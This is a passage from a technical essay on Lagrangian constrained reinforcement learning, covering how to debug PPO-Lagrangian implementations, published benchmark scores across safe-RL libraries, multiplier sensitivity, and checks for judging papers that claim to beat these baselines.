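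Averaging the cost over many episodes can delay the multiplier's response. OmniSafe has a setting for how many recent episodes its logged average covers, and it probably updates the multiplier from that average. If the window covers all five batches from the multiplier section, with episode costs of 60, 55, 40, 25 and 15, the average after the last batch is 39, so the multiplier keeps rising although the robot is already 10 below its budget. With plain steps at $\eta = 0.01$, $\lambda$ ends at 1.28 instead of 0.70. The simplest choice is a window no longer than one batch.

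FSRL's defaults need the most changes before a comparison. The default budget is 10, and the integral gain is very small. When the cost is 35 over budget, the proportional term adds 1.75 to $\lambda$ at once, while the integral term grows by only 0.0175 per update. If the agent needs a lasting multiplier of 1, the integral term takes about 57 such updates to reach it, so a short run may end above the budget. FSRL's *Get Started* tutorial trains on a car task from a different suite, Bullet-Safety-Gym, and FSRL's example scripts have a flag that loads task-specific settings. FSRL's evaluation script can load the best saved model instead of the last one, which makes scores look better than an average over final policies.

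The effects of the remaining differences are less clear. SafePO's PPO version uses minibatches of 64 and up to 10 passes over the data, or up to about 3,100 gradient steps per batch. Spoor and colleagues use minibatches of 1,024 and up to 20 passes, or up to about 400 steps, with much larger networks of two 512-unit layers. Because the codebases differ in all these settings at once, we can't tell from the published scores how much each one matters.

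### An order of work

Mistakes are easiest to find when parts are added one at a time. The first run should be ordinary PPO or TRPO, with the cost recorded but not used. On PointGoal1, OmniSafe reports a return of 25.44 and a cost of 55.72 for PPO after 10 million steps, and 27.20 and 45.88 for TRPO. A program that gets a similar return and a cost of zero is not reading the cost. If the return is far too low, the fault is in the ordinary reinforcement learning code, and adding a multiplier would only hide it.

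The unconstrained scores are only a rough guide, even between established libraries. In OmniSafe's own comparison on the velocity tasks, its PPO scored 4,296 on Ant, Tianshou's scored 2,607 and Stable-Baselines3's scored 1,781. On HalfCheetah, OmniSafe's PPO scored the lowest of the three at 3,507, while Tianshou's scored 6,299. OmniSafe's table of safe algorithms lists a PPO return of 5,978 on the same Ant task, probably because those runs lasted 10 million steps and the comparison runs only one million. The number of steps is therefore the first thing to match.

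The next runs keep $\lambda$ fixed. At $\lambda = 0$ the learning curve should match the unconstrained one, apart from random variation. A small value such as 0.1 should give nearly the unconstrained behaviour, and a large one such as 10 should give a much lower cost and usually a much lower return. Spoor and colleagues ran this test on eight tasks, with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and ten seeds for each. Return and cost both fell as $\lambda$ rose, except over small ranges of $\lambda$ on PointPush1 and the Hopper velocity task, where the return rose slightly. They think smoothing across very noisy seeds may explain the exceptions. An implementation without their gradient rescaling may need values outside the range 0.1 to 10.

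If the cost doesn't respond to a fixed multiplier, the fault must be in the cost signal, the cost critic or the combined advantage, since nothing is updating $\lambda$ yet.

The last runs turn on the multiplier update. With a budget of 1,000, which a 1,000-step episode with a cost of 0 or 1 per step can never exceed, $\lambda$ should fall to zero and stay there, and the return should match the unconstrained agent's. The budget can then be lowered to 25, and the average $\lambda$ from the end of that run can be used as a fixed multiplier in a new run as a further check. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, Spoor and colleagues got a return of 23.80 and a cost of 25.48 with a fixed multiplier chosen from their sweep, and 22.83 and 25.52 with the learned one. On PointCircle1, however, their fixed multiplier ended at a cost of 4.75 with the same budget, so a mismatch between the two runs doesn't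 prove that the code is wrong.

Each of their 35-million-step runs took about 23 CPU core-hours, so a 10-million-step run should take about 7. The checks cover five settings: one unconstrained, two with fixed multipliers, one with a loose budget and one with the real budget. With five seeds each, that makes 25 runs and about 165 core-hours, or roughly ten hours on a 16-core machine.

### Scores to compare with

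*OmniSafe* (2023), the paper that introduced the library, reports that its developers tested their algorithms on Safety Gym and velocity tasks to confirm that the results agreed with those of the original papers. OmniSafe publishes the scores, measured after 10 million steps with a cost budget of 25. The table gives return and cost for three tasks.

| Agent | PointGoal1 | CarButton1 | Ant velocity |
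|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25.44 / 55.72 | 17.51 / 373.98 | 5,978 / 958 |
| TRPO | 27.20 / 45.88 | 21.98 / 343.22 | 6,027 / 933 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.96 / 25.80 | 0.33 / 55.50 | 3,262 / 12 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.51 / 22.98 | −0.38 / 37.54 | 3,042 / 20 |
| RCPO | 15.27 / 30.56 | −2.04 / 43.48 | 3,140 / 12 |
| CPO | 20.46 / 28.84 | 0.82 / 37.86 | 3,099 / 14 |

Ant velocity is the best task to begin with. All four constrained agents are within budget and their returns differ by only about 7%, so a correct program should get similar results. PointGoal1 is harder and separates the methods better.

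CarButton1 is a poor test of correctness because every constrained agent exceeds the budget and gets almost no return, and many broken programs would score about the same. The task is more useful for catching scores that are too good. If a new PPO-Lagrangian program reports a return of 10 within the budget, it is most likely missing some of the costs. A better return within the budget is possible, though. OmniSafe also tested a version of PPO based on early-terminated episodes, which got a return of 4.47 at a cost of exactly 25.00, probably because each episode stopped once the budget ran out.

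### How much the scores vary

PPO-Lagrangian's cost on PointGoal1 is 25.80, with a standard deviation of 34.99. The standard deviation is 8.45 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 19.15 for RCPO and 7.76 for CPO. PPO-Lagrangian looks about four times as variable as TRPO-Lagrangian, but their standard deviations probably measure different things.

The benchmark script uses five seeds, and ten evaluation episodes for each would give 50 episodes per score. The average costs are all multiples of 0.02, which is consistent with averaging 50 whole numbers. A standard deviation can describe either the 50 episodes or the five seed averages, which vary less.

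P3O, another PPO-based method in the same table, has a mean cost of 31.10 on PointGoal1, with a standard deviation of 80.03. Five non-negative seed averages with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 70, so this one must have been computed over single episodes. PPO and TRPO without constraints have standard deviations of 35.55 and 11.27, a ratio of 3.2. Averaging ten episodes per seed would produce that ratio if the episodes were independent. OmniSafe's standard deviations were therefore probably computed over episodes for PPO-based agents and over seed averages for TRPO-based agents.

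If that is right, the two Lagrangian agents have similar uncertainty in their average cost: $34.99/\sqrt{50} \approx 4.9$ for PPO-Lagrangian and $8.45/\sqrt{5} \approx 3.8$ for TRPO-Lagrangian. The difference between their costs, 2.8, is well within this uncertainty. A new PPO-Lagrangian program tested on 50 episodes has an error of about the same size, so any cost from about 12 to 40 is consistent with the published 25.80. The real range is somewhat wider, because the ten episodes of one seed share a policy and are not independent. A cost of 30 is therefore no reason to search for a bug, though a cost of exactly 25 in one run is also only weak evidence that the program is correct.

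Returns are a more precise test. PPO-Lagrangian's return has a standard deviation of 6.95, so the standard error of its mean over 50 episodes is about 1. A new implementation with the same settings should therefore have a mean return of roughly 10 to 16.

The measurement method also has to match. Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of training, which is 1,750 episodes per seed, instead of running a separate evaluation. The standard deviation of their cost for PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 is only 0.56 over ten seeds, partly because each seed's figure averages so many episodes. By default, FSRL evaluates the policy using its most likely action instead of sampling one. The multiplier controls the cost of the policy when it samples actions, and the cost without sampling can be higher or lower, so the two should not be compared.

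### Newer scores and other libraries

PPO-Lagrangian can do much better than it does in OmniSafe's table. Spoor and colleagues trained it for 35 million steps with the larger networks and got a return of 22.83 on PointGoal1 at a cost of 25.52. That return is 76% higher than OmniSafe's 12.96, at almost the same cost. On Ant velocity, their return of 3,387 was only 4% higher, at a cost of 27.75, so the settings evidently matter much more on PointGoal1. Their experiments don't show whether the longer training, the larger networks, the gradient rescaling or the higher initial multiplier made the difference.

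A researcher who plans to train for 10 million steps should aim for OmniSafe's scores, and one who can train for 35 million should aim for the newer scores. An implementation that takes 35 million steps to match 12.96 probably performs worse than the algorithm can.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced *Safety-Gymnasium*, the maintained successor of Safety Gym, together with SafePO. They ran SafePO and OpenAI's starter code on the same tasks, with three seeds and a budget of 25. The next table lists the PointGoal1 results alongside OmniSafe's, with returns as a share of unconstrained PPO's.

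| Agent | OmniSafe | SafePO | Starter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 / 25.8 | 0.47 / 37.5 | 0.66 / 19.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.73 / 23.0 | 0.72 / 22.8 | 0.65 / 23.5 |
| CPO | 0.80 / 28.8 | 0.78 / 27.5 | 0.81 / 49.8 |

TRPO-Lagrangian gives the most consistent results of the three, so it is a good first target. OmniSafe and SafePO agree closely, but the same group at Peking University wrote both, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent codebases. In a fourth codebase, RL-Safety-Algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian reached only 0.33 of PPO's return, at a cost of 18. PPO-Lagrangian's return was well below TRPO-Lagrangian's in the two newer libraries but equal to it in the starter code, so the gap between the two algorithms probably depends on the implementation.

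### Why CPO looks better than in 2019

CPO was over budget on nearly every task in 2019. In OmniSafe's scores, it ends with a cost of 28.84 on PointGoal1 and has the highest return of the constrained agents in the table. Its excess cost, as a share of unconstrained PPO's, averages about 0.16 over OmniSafe's eight Goal and Button tasks with the Point and Car robots. The 2019 averages were 0.35 for the Point tasks and 0.36 for the Car tasks, but they also include the Push tasks.

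Several things changed between the two sets of scores. Ji and colleagues adjusted the Point and Car robots' physical parameters to stop them oscillating too much, and replaced the interface to the physics simulator. OmniSafe uses smaller networks and batches than the 2019 experiments, and the smaller batches give 500 policy updates in 10 million steps instead of 333. It uses five seeds instead of three and takes its scores from evaluation episodes, while Ray and colleagues used data from training. The newer code may also normalise observations, and its developers may have tuned CPO differently.

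Ji and colleagues ran old and new code on the same tasks, which helps narrow this down. The starter code's CPO ended with a cost of 1.99 to 3.65 times the budget on the four navigation tasks, and SafePO's with 1.10 to 1.75 times. The environment can't explain this difference, so most of the improvement probably comes from the code and its settings. On PointGoal1, SafePO's CPO halved the cost with almost no loss of return. On PointButton1 it was also safer, but its return fell from 0.70 to 0.12 of PPO's, so part of the improvement there is just due to the agent being more cautious.

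None of these comparisons tested which code change mattered. A researcher could find out by running SafePO's CPO with observation normalisation off, then with 256-unit networks, then with 30,000-step batches.

In the newer scores, CPO still has higher costs than TRPO-Lagrangian on OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks. It exceeds the budget on all eight, with an average cost of 40, while TRPO-Lagrangian averages 29. TRPO-Lagrangian also has the higher return on five of the eight, the reverse of the 2019 ranking on return. On OmniSafe's six velocity tasks, CPO always stays within the budget. In SafePO's scores, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each stay within the budget on 8 of 20 navigation tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian does so on 14, often with a lower return.

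## How they became default comparisons and how to judge a claimed win

After the 2019 starter code, OmniSafe and SafePO appeared in 2023, with SafePO released alongside Safety-Gymnasium. Both libraries include PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, so a researcher with a new constrained method could get both baselines by installing either library. By 2026 the two methods had spread well beyond simulated robots.

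### Where they appear in 2026

In one task of *PowerZooJax*, an agent switches 54 generators on and off over a simulated day on a transmission network. Ordinary PPO runs the network for £1.58 million a day, but it overloads power lines in 36% of evaluations and leaves too little reserve capacity in 7%. PPO-Lagrangian cuts the overloads to 6% and eliminates the reserve shortfalls, at £3.50 million a day. A simple rule that switches generators on from cheapest to most expensive, ignoring line limits, costs £2.89 million, and keeping every generator running costs £4.34 million. When every line's rating is cut to 85%, PPO overloads lines in 49% of evaluations and PPO-Lagrangian in 16%. PPO-Lagrangian is the only constrained learner in this comparison, so the results show what its added safety costs, but not whether another method could achieve it for less.

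Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, use TRPO-Lagrangian to compare ways of personalising treatment. They build simulated sepsis patients from intensive-care records and train policies on a model of one patient, a cluster of similar patients or the whole population. On 70 test patients, with treatment decisions at fixed intervals, the average organ-failure score (lower is better) is 6.41 for the individual policies, 7.23 for the cluster policies and 7.96 for the population policies. The individual policies are tested on the same patient models they were trained on, so their score is a best case. Each policy was trained with only one seed.

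Other researchers build new methods on top of PPO-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, use a pretrained model that scores how well a camera image matches a sentence such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They add the average danger score $\bar c$ to the multiplier update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_1 (J_C - d) + \eta_2(\bar c - \tau)\big),$$

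where $\tau$ is a danger threshold. The idea is to raise the multiplier before collisions pile up. To do this they replaced OmniSafe's multiplier class and left the policy loss alone.

Li and colleagues learn the cost function from people's judgements of which of two trajectories is safer, then optimise a policy under the learned cost. A Lagrangian learner can do the optimisation unmodified, because it needs only a cost for each step and a limit, but any error in the learned cost will affect it. Li and colleagues warn that the standard preference model tends to underestimate the average cost when a few episodes have very high costs. A multiplier updated from such estimates would fall while the policy was still unsafe.

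The methods spread because a Lagrangian agent needs no model of the environment, no safe policy to start from and no list of dangerous states. They are also a small addition to almost any learning algorithm. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) added a multiplier and a cost critic to SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored data. The resulting agent stayed within budget on all four tasks tested. Its reward was 4,988 against PPO-Lagrangian's 2,719 on a task where a humanoid walks under a low ceiling, but lower than PPO-Lagrangian's on two others.

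Convenience has a cost for the literature, though. A baseline that takes one command to run is easy to run with poor settings.

### PPO-Lagrangian against six other constrained methods

CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks that runs entirely on a graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues used it to compare PPO and seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, for 24 settings. Each agent trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds, and counted as safe if its average episode cost was below 25. The safe agent with the highest return won the setting.

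| Method | How it handles cost | Wins out of 24 | Settings within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with fixed penalty | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | Multiplier from a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while cost is over budget | 8 | 71% |
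| FOCOPS | Cost limit inside a trust-region update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates reward steps and cost steps | 3 | 58% |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method and the only one within budget on every setting at levels 2 and 3, but it often got lower returns as a result. On Point Goal at level 2, it earned a return of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, leaving most of its budget unused, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. At level 3, PPO-Lagrangian earned 7.0 and P3O earned 56.0.

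Like the 2019 ranking, these counts disqualify an agent for going even slightly over the cost budget. The PID version exceeded it on five settings, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. PPO-Lagrangian won Point Goal at level 1 with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, because FOCOPS had a higher return of 37.2 but a cost of 25.1. P3O won the hardest task for a six-legged robot with a return of 0.1, since every agent within budget had learned to do almost nothing.

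Tuning matters more than the choice of method on some tasks. The main comparison uses a PPO clipping range of 0.3, a default that came from training robots without constraints. In a separate test on Point Push at level 1, with three seeds and 300 million steps, Tomilin and colleagues lowered it to 0.1, and PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from 25.3 to 81.2 at a cost of 24.9. The clipping range has nothing to do with safety, but changing it moved PPO-Lagrangian ahead of FOCOPS, which doesn't clip and earned 50.3 in the same test. By contrast, raising the multiplier's learning rate tenfold changed PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Goal only from 34.5 to 34.1.

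Tomilin and colleagues report that no method exceeded the budget at any point in training on the low-ceiling task at level 1. PPO-Lagrangian should then have matched PPO, but it earned 2,793 and PPO earned 5,230. The gap may come from variation between seeds, from individual seeds exceeding the budget early on, or from a difference in the code.

### How return and cost change with the multiplier

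CRAX compares methods at one budget. Spoor and colleagues (October 2025, revised and retitled March 2026) asked what return is available at each level of cost. For each of their eight tasks, they plotted the average return and cost of PPO under the 25 fixed multipliers. The curve estimates the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both return and cost.

A fixed multiplier is hard to set because the resulting cost can be very sensitive to it. If $R(C)$ is the best return at cost $C$, the agent maximises $R(C) - \lambda C$ and settles where the frontier's slope equals the multiplier, $R'(C) = \lambda$. On an invented frontier $R = 10\sqrt{C}$, whose slope is $5/\sqrt{C}$, a multiplier of 1 gives a cost of 25, 1.25 gives 16, and 0.8 gives about 39. An error of about a quarter in $\lambda$ can therefore miss the budget badly. If the frontier is almost straight, its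 slope hardly changes, so a tiny change in $\lambda$ can move the agent from one end to the other.

The frontiers that Spoor and colleagues found differ in shape by task. On PointCircle1, return falls steeply once cost drops below about 20 and barely changes above that. On PointButton1, the frontier is close to a straight line. On the Hopper velocity task, it is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

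Their best fixed multipliers vary accordingly. These values apply only with rescaled cost gradients. The second budget is 10 for the navigation tasks and 400 for the velocity tasks.

| Task | Best λ at budget 25 | Best λ at second budget | Recommended budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 2.31 | 4.67 | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | 4.33 | 7.95 | 50, 150 |
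| PointPush1 | 0.73 | 2.24 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper velocity | 1.11 | 0.07 | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d velocity | 1.19 | 0.53 | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 1.70 | 0.79 | 5, 400 |
| Ant velocity | 1.28 | 0.61 | 5, 400 |

At a budget of 25, the best multiplier for PointButton1 is about six times the best one for PointPush1, even with the rescaling. The value of 0.07 for Hopper must be an extrapolation, because the smallest multiplier in the sweep was 0.1.

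Spoor and colleagues then compared the best fixed multiplier with the ordinary update rule and their very slow PID version on 16 combinations of task and budget. By their figures, the ordinary rule kept the average cost within budget in 12 combinations, and the other two in nine each. Among the methods that stayed within budget, the ordinary rule had the highest return in seven combinations, the PID version in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, all three were slightly over.

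A learned multiplier can beat the best fixed one because the best fixed value is chosen from a smoothed average over noisy runs, and the same multiplier gives a different cost with each seed. A learned multiplier pushes every seed toward the budget. On the Walker2d task with a budget of 400, the standard deviation of cost across seeds was 59 when the multiplier was learned with the ordinary update rule and 319 when it was fixed. The fixed-multiplier scores are therefore not an upper limit, and a small gap between them and a learned multiplier's scores doesn't prove that the update rule can't be improved.

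The budget affects which method looks good. On PointGoal1, lowering it from 25 to 10 cut the ordinary rule's return by about 70%, to 6.62. On PointCircle1, the same change made no real difference to the return. On PointButton1, the return at a budget of 10 was only 0.47, so a comparison there mostly measures which agent does the least harm while making almost no progress on the task.

For this reason, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at several budgets, with at least one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. The advice is sound, but the specific budgets they recommend are less certain. They chose them from the slopes of PPO's frontiers, and an early test with SAC on PointCircle1 gave a different frontier. Their comparison of update rules also used only five of the 17 recommended budgets.

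### A budget that made no difference

Testing several budgets also shows whether the constraint is working at all. Tetteh and Fleming ran this test on a Safety-Gymnasium racing track with barricades inside the racing line, using PPO-Lagrangian with a reward bonus from the image model but without the danger term in the multiplier update.

| Budget | Return | Episode cost | Cost over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
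| 15 | 63.8 | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 40.7 | 15.7 |
| 35 | 63.9 | 46.5 | 11.5 |

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that tightening the budget only widens the violation and that an ordinary Lagrangian method has no usable trade-off between return and cost on this track. But the violation widens only because the budget fell while the cost stayed the same. The runs used one seed and a million steps, a tenth of the training behind OmniSafe's published scores. The figure for a budget of 25 may not come from a single run at all, since it equals the three-seed average in their main results.

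A simpler explanation is the multiplier's optimiser. Tetteh and Fleming start $\lambda$ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035 in OmniSafe, so they probably use Adam. Adam's step size depends little on the size of the violation, so $\lambda$ would follow nearly the same path in all three runs while the cost stays over 40. They describe some of their runs as lasting 50 epochs, and with one update per epoch $\lambda$ could not rise much above 1.75. A longer run or a higher starting value would test this.

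Tomilin and colleagues got the expected result with longer training. They ran PPO-Lagrangian at budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each budget on every task. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it to 35 increased return, as it should if the frontier gets flatter at higher costs.

### What to check in a paper that claims a win

A new method beats PPO-Lagrangian in most papers that propose one. The following checks help separate a better algorithm from a weaker baseline.

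- Did the authors tune the baselines as much as their own method? Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, took their baselines from OmniSafe and set their own method's main safety parameter to 0.5 on the velocity tasks and 0.1 on the navigation tasks. Adjusting one method for each group of tasks gives it an advantage unless the baselines get the same treatment. PPO's ordinary settings need tuning too, as the clipping range in CRAX shows.
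- Does the method win at several budgets? A win at 25 alone may come from the shape of one task's frontier.
- How much cost did the agent run up during training? On CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and P3O all ended within budget but exceeded it on the way, P3O by more than the whole budget on average. Tomilin and colleagues measure this with the average excess as a share of the budget, $\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max(\hat C(t)-d,\,0)\,dt$, where $\hat C(t)$ is the episode cost after $t$ steps. Unlike the cost rate of the 2019 experiments, it ignores cost within the budget.
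- Are there at least five seeds? In CRAX, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Three seeds can also look better than they are. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three happened to agree.
- Do the baselines include TRPO-Lagrangian and a tuned PID version? TRPO-Lagrangian had a much higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 in OmniSafe's scores, so beating the weaker of the two proves less. Hazra and colleagues include a PID version but don't list TRPO-Lagrangian, and CRAX leaves it out as well.
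- Did all the methods run in the same library, for the same number of steps? Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant velocity task in CRAX and in OmniSafe. Both reached a return near 3,000, but CRAX got there after about 1.0 million steps and OmniSafe after about 1.9 million. A comparison across the two libraries at one million steps would show a large win for the same algorithm.

### The checks applied to the racing paper

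Tetteh and Fleming claim that only their full method achieves both a substantial return and a cost within the budget of 25 on the hardest racing track. This method also reduces the image model's influence on frames where its scores are ambiguous. It has a return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5, compared with 0.7 and 55.8 for PPO-Lagrangian.

Tetteh and Fleming ran every method in OmniSafe for the same million steps and plotted cost throughout training, so the paper does well on those two checks. It does less well on tuning, because they searched over the new method's extra weights but left the baselines at OmniSafe's defaults. On the hardest of their driving tasks in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, they reran their own method with $\lambda$ starting at 0.5, and the share of episodes with a cost over four times the budget fell from 31% to 25%. The table compares this with PPO-Lagrangian's old figure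 of 33%, so they apparently didn't rerun PPO-Lagrangian with the higher starting value.

The new method has results only at a budget of 25. It has five seeds on the racing track, where most baselines have three. In an ablation with three seeds, its cost was 30.5, which is over budget, so the claim depends on the extra seeds or on the recalibrated weighting in the main results. TRPO-Lagrangian is missing from the comparison. The PID version appears only on the hardest track, where it met the budget with a cost of 22.8 but had a return of 0.2.

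The returns may not be comparable. The image model adds a bonus of up to 0.1 per step, or 100 over a 1,000-step episode. PPO without the bonus earns between 1.3 and 1.6 on the three tracks. The three PPO-based and CPO-based agents that receive the full bonus from separate reward and danger scores earn about 64 on every track, with almost no variation between seeds. This suggests that the reported return includes the bonus and consists mostly of it. If so, the gap between 31.8 and 0.7 is a poor measure of how well the cars drive. Reporting the track's reward without the bonus for every method would settle the question.

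The danger term in the multiplier update, the paper's central idea, made almost no difference on its own. Cost was 40.2 with it and 40.7 without it (p = 0.5).

The result on MetaDrive's medium task is stronger. The share of episodes with a cost over four times the budget fell from 41% with PPO-Lagrangian to 26% with the full method, over 100 test episodes each, with a 95% interval for the change from −26 to −5 percentage points. A bonus in the reward can't inflate that measure directly. But the 100 episodes come from only five trained policies per method, and episodes from one policy tend to be similar. If the interval treats them as independent, it is too narrow, and comparing the five policies' averages would be a fairer test.
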